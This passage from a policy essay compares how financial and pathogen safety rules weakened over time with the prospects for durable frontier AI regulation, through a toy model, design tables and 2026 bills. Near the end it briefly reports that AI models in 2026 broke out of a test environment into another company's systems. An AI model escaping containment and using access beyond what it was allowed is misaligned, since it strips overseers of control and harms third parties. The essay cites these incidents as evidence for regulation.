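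Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, cites Downs and adds a step missing from the issue-attention cycle, taken from the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A crisis interrupts this advantage. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee thinks a crisis encourages "political entrepreneurs" to take on the cost of organising the public, which they would not do in an ordinary year.

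The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis, shows several ways a rule can weaken. By 2018 regulators had loosened its limits on banks trading for their own profit, and Congress had raised the size at which a bank faces the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The act also required regulators to restrict bonuses that reward excessive risk, but they wrote elaborate drafts and never adopted any. Coffee considers this the worst defeat. It happened without a repeal and before the 2016 election of a president who favoured deregulation.

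By contrast, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept ordinary banks out of underwriting securities, barely changed for half a century. Regulators began to loosen it in the 1980s, and Congress repealed its main restrictions in 1999. Coffee suggests that people after 1929 understood and liked that the law kept banks small. Nobody feels strongly about the exact leverage ratio of a large bank. If Coffee is right, AI rules have a problem, because people are unlikely to care more about a threshold of 10^26 computing operations than about a leverage ratio. A duty to report serious accidents to the government would be easier to explain and probably easier to defend.

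Coffee accepts that loosening a rule sometimes corrects a mistake. A 2002 law on company accounts required audits that cost small firms too much, and $50 billion in assets was probably too low a threshold for stricter bank oversight. But $250 billion may have been too high, he wrote, and in 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with roughly $200 billion. Romano, in *Dodd-Frank’s Regulatory Morass*, puts more of the blame on the original act and traces the high cost of carrying it out to its political origins. If legislators write a bad law in a panic, weakening it later may be an improvement.

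Europe had retreated much less by 2018. Coffee argues that this is because no single party can win control of the European Union, so lobbyists have no one leader to persuade, and both reform and reversal go slowly. He also warned that the European retreat might just come later. The AI Act supports both views, since the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses within two years but could not cancel them quickly.

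### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how much durability matters. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from the pathogen cases. Suppose a field either has a safety rule or has none. Triggers create a rule at a rate of *a* per year when there is none, and politics removes it at a rate of *b* per year when there is one. Let *p* be the share of time that a rule is in force. Over a long period, rules must be created as often as they are removed, so *a*(1 − *p*) = *bp*, which gives *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

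With a trigger every 15 years, *a* is 1/15, or about 0.067. If *b* is 0.10, a rule lasts 10 years on average, and the gap before the next one averages 15 years. The field then has a rule for 10 years in every 25, or 40 percent of the time.

| Assumption | Average life of a rule | Average gap | Share of time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger every 15 years, 10% yearly rate of loss | 10 years | 15 years | 40% |
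| Rate of loss halved to 5% | 20 years | 15 years | 57% |
| Triggers twice as frequent, 10% rate of loss | 10 years | 7.5 years | 57% |
| Rate of loss cut to 1% | 100 years | 15 years | 87% |

Halving the rate at which rules are lost helps exactly as much as doubling the number of triggers. Making rules last longer is the better option because many triggers are accidents. The last row uses the 1 percent yearly chance of termination that Berry, Burden and Howell found for young federal programmes.

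The model treats a rule as either present or absent, so it misses any loosening short of repeal. It assumes that rules are lost at a constant rate, although real programmes are less likely to end after their first decade and more likely to end after an election. A trigger has no effect in the model if a rule already exists, whereas a real accident might strengthen the rule or save it from repeal. The model also leaves out the possibility that good rules prevent the accidents that would have renewed support for them. It gives a rule against an imaginary danger the same score as a useful one.

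For AI, the next few years could matter more than the next century, so the long-run average may also be the wrong thing to calculate. If a rule exists today, the chance that one is in force *t* years from now is *p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*), counting cases in which the rule disappears and a new trigger restores it. After five years, the chance is 66 percent with the original numbers and 81 percent with half the rate of loss.

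### Eight design choices

Legislators can lower the rate of loss in several ways, and each has a price.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost | Pathogen case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute instead of guidance | No president or agency can drop it alone | Mistakes take longer to fix | The 2002 select agent law still binds every holder, but its 60-day limit on emergency waivers made CDC reluctant to list the COVID-19 virus |
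| Independent regulator | Nobody polices work that they also promote | It must build its own expertise | Britain's workplace safety regulator still knows which premises modify organisms; NIH gave up its records |
| Stable funding | Enforcement continues after interest fades | Legislators lose some control, and fee payers may gain it | Select agent inspections fell by about 14 percent in 2025, when federal funding lapsed for 43 days |
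| Groups with a stake | Someone defends the rule when officials ask for comments | They may also defend useless requirements | All 37 comments to CDC on *Brucella* in 2024 favoured removal |
| Regular public reporting | Outsiders can see weak enforcement | Reports may expose secrets, and fear of embarrassment may discourage candour | The health department did not publish which proposals NIH had declined to refer for P3CO review |
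| Scheduled review | Officials must look for both outdated rules and neglected dangers | Lobbyists get a regular opening | The two-yearly select agent reviews have removed some agents and added others |
| Expiry date | Useless rules end without a fight | Useful ones do too | The House recombinant DNA bill of 1978 would have lapsed after two years, when Congress was holding almost no hearings on the subject |
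| Evidence before loosening | Inconvenience alone is not enough to relax a rule | Harmless work stays restricted while someone does the studies | NIH had good studies of K-12 by January 1980, but much less on the other hosts it relaxed that November |

A statute protects only the rules Congress writes into it. In *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, Lavertu (2013) compared 247 major laws from 1947 to 1992 with Gallup polls about the country's most important problem. By one measure, laws on subjects the public seldom worries about had 48 percent more provisions leaving decisions to agencies, probably because organised groups expect to do better with an agency once the public stops paying attention. Lavertu quotes a financial lobbyist's estimate that Dodd-Frank settled no more than 25 percent of the details.

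An AI statute that told an agency to "set appropriate standards" would therefore be only slightly more durable than guidance. The provisions most worth writing into the statute itself are the duty to report, the power to inspect, and protection for staff who speak up, because these don't depend on predicting which model will be dangerous in three years.

Independence is also weaker protection than it seems. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a separate body with its own funding, but in 2018, after Congress had repealed some of its rules and exempted smaller banks, Coffee described it as weak and muted. An AI regulator's independence from the industry may be harder to secure than its independence from the president, because the regulator would have to hire people whom developers can pay many times more. Some of those it hired would also expect to return to the industry.

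Fees can steady a regulator's budget, as permit fees do in Cambridge, Massachusetts, but a regulator that depends on fees from a few AI companies would have good reason to keep them happy. A levy fixed by statute would reduce this risk, because the companies could not withhold the money after an unwelcome inspection.

Groups with a stake in a rule may be the most useful item on the list and are certainly the hardest to create by decree. Patashnik ranks organised supporters above public opinion as a source of durability. A law that required outside audits of frontier models would create a profession with an interest in keeping it. Insurers might come to depend on the audits, and a developer that had already paid for good safeguards might not want a careless rival to escape the expense. Such supporters could just as easily defend pointless paperwork, but a debate with organised groups on both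 sides is a better way to find out whether a rule is worth keeping than one with only one side organised, as in the *Brucella* case.

Patashnik advises putting expiry dates on programmes whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, such as dental care for pensioners. Programmes with scattered beneficiaries, he argues, should be as permanent as possible, or at least last a decade. Safety rules belong in this second group because the people they protect are scattered. If an expiry date is still needed to get a bill passed, as it may be, ten years is much better than two.

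Expiry dates can also apply to permissions instead of rules. A select agent registration normally lasts three years, but the duty to register has no end date, so the public stays protected if a laboratory lets its registration lapse. An approval to deploy a frontier model could expire in the same way unless the developer renewed its safety evidence.

### Rules that are hard to undo or rules that adapt

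People who agree that frontier AI needs rules disagree about how easy those rules should be to change. The case for making them hard to undo starts with the fact that laws and programmes are most likely to be ended in their first decade. If companies know that a rule may be repealed after the next election, they have little reason to invest in complying with it, because waiting is cheaper. And a rule that officials can loosen quickly will face constant pressure from an industry that says, often sincerely, that it is losing a race.

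One argument against long-lasting AI rules is that nobody yet knows enough to write one worth keeping for decades. The 2023 order's computing threshold looked dated within two years. A statute full of such numbers could burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and Congress might take years to correct it. There is also a democratic objection to entrenchment, which is that a government elected to loosen AI rules should be able to do so, even if it is making a mistake. Levinson and Sachs, two legal scholars, argue that politicians can constrain their successors through ordinary policy, by strengthening allies or weakening opponents, as effectively as through formal rules that would alarm constitutional lawyers. Some of Patashnik's advice for making reforms last could be criticized for doing this.

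One compromise is to fix the duties in law and let officials adjust the technical thresholds. The EU's AI Act works partly like this, since the Commission can change the computing threshold for the most advanced models without a new act. But changing a threshold can remove most of the protection even if the duties stay in law. In 2018, Congress released many large banks from strict supervision by raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion.

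The procedure for changing a threshold therefore matters as much as who may change it. NIH's procedure of December 1978 was open to everyone but mainly helped the researchers whom the rules slowed down. An adaptive AI rule would need to give someone a duty to propose tightening it, and to require published evidence for any change in either direction. Otherwise, changes will usually loosen the rule.

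American administrative law already slows such changes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects that criteria for certifying or restricting models would count as substantive rules. An agency would have to publish them for comment, and a White House office would review the significant ones. But there are exceptions for military matters, foreign affairs and emergencies, and the paper says AI rules could foreseeably fall under them. An agency that used an exception to tighten a rule quickly in a crisis could later use it to relax the rule with equally little notice.

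### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several proposals concern how long safety evidence stays valid. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, addresses the problem that a rule covers a whole class of models, while an audit shows only that one model complied on one date. If the provider later changes the model behind its service, the audit describes a model that customers no longer use. The study proposes testing a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence can still apply when one model is replaced. This is sensible for traits that tend to persist, such as bias, but it would be a risky way to look for new abilities, because the next model may be able to do something the last one could not.

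*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows a method from aviation. Under DO-330, a standard for the tools used to build aircraft software, certain changes to a tool require a new qualification, and the applicant has to prove that a change does not matter. The paper proposes that AI governance documents state when they stop being valid and name the events that require a new check, such as a large change to the collection of documents that a system consults for its answers. It found no current AI governance instrument with such a statement, so each remains valid indefinitely by default.

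Like the 1976 principle, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction relaxed. It would suit frontier models well if the event were observable, such as a new training run or access to new tools. Deciding which changes count would be difficult, though. Aviation engineers can say what a tool is supposed to do and check whether it still does it, while AI developers are often surprised by what their models can do. A developer that had to prove a negative after every small update might stop making safety updates.

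Regulators have tried milder versions. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the EU's AI Act applies its requirements for high-risk systems again after a "substantial modification". It also describes the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical software that learns, in which the manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will keep them safe, then monitors the software in use. A hospital tool for reading scans has a narrow purpose, so its maker can plausibly list next year's changes. The maker of a general-purpose model can't do this with much confidence, but it could at least commit to repeating certain tests after each change.

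The competing bills in Congress differ over how much to replace. The June 2026 House draft, which Tech Times calls the Great American AI Act, would put existing federal programmes into statute, making them harder for a president to abolish. It would also override state laws for three years. Unusually, if Congress then did nothing, regulation would be restored instead of ended, because the states would get their powers back. But three years is a long time to suspend state protections in a field that changes this quickly.

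The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, came in July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes it as a possible first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

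A duty of care is the most adaptable rule in any of these proposals. It requires a company to be as careful as the circumstances demand, so the standard can rise without an amendment as people learn more. But a developer may not find out what the duty required until after something has gone wrong. The power to block a release is stronger, but an administration that disliked the law could leave it in place and never block anything. If the law also overrode state laws, it would remove the main backup. When NIH relaxed the national rules, Cambridge was able to keep its own only because no federal law prevented it.

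### How far the comparison with pathogens holds

The lessons from laboratories transfer unevenly to AI, most obviously because AI changes faster. K-12 was the same organism in 1980 as in 1975, so each experiment added to what scientists knew about it, and after ten years they knew a lot. Frontier developers replace their best models within months. A good safety record for one model is some evidence about its developer's methods but much weaker evidence about the next model. Waiting for experience before relaxing a rule worked well for K-12, but with AI that experience could always be with last year's system. A process as slow as the select agent reviews would be useless for setting AI thresholds.

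Private funding weakens the comparison further. NIH set its rules as conditions on grants, so they did not bind companies without grants. Similar conditions would miss nearly all of frontier AI, because private investors and the companies' own revenue pay for the largest models. The government can instead refuse to buy from a developer that breaks the rules, but a company with hundreds of millions of other users can survive losing that business. Frontier AI therefore needs a statute more than recombinant DNA research did. Passing one will also be harder, because biotechnology companies were small and new in 1977, while the leading AI developers and their backers include some of the richest companies in the world.

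The small number of developers can both help and hinder a regulator. The select agent programme oversaw 230 organisations in 2024, while the June House draft named only four companies for its audits. A modest team of inspectors could get to know four companies very well. But Olson's argument implies that four companies will also find it easier to act together than 230 laboratories would, and a regulator that oversees only four companies may come to share their views. The number to oversee may also grow, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can run it and no inspector can take it back.

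AI also gets more attention than laboratories do, because people use it at work and at home and have opinions about it. Lavertu's results suggest that Congress would therefore leave fewer decisions about AI to agencies. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that the rules would also be less settled, because politicians keep returning to policies that people care about. Gain-of-function research since 2020, whose rules rival administrations kept rewriting rather than forgetting, is probably a better guide than recombinant DNA.

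The comparison with frontier AI is weakest in what later evidence suggested about the risk. Within five years of Asilomar, experiments and experience suggested that E. coli K-12 was much safer than scientists had feared. The frontier AI incidents of 2026 mostly point the other way. Models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, which is comparable to finding K-12 established in a technician's gut in 1976. Some of the increase in reported AI incidents may come from wider use and closer scrutiny, as it probably did with select agent releases. None of the AI incidents caused a catastrophe, and some fears may yet prove exaggerated, as OpenAI seems to have concluded about persuasion.

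If a rule could be loosened only on evidence, regulators could act on such findings one at a time. They could drop a test for a danger that repeated studies had failed to find, while keeping the duty to report break-ins. They could not reasonably use the evidence of 2026 to exempt the most common kind of work altogether, as NIH did for K-12 in July 1981.
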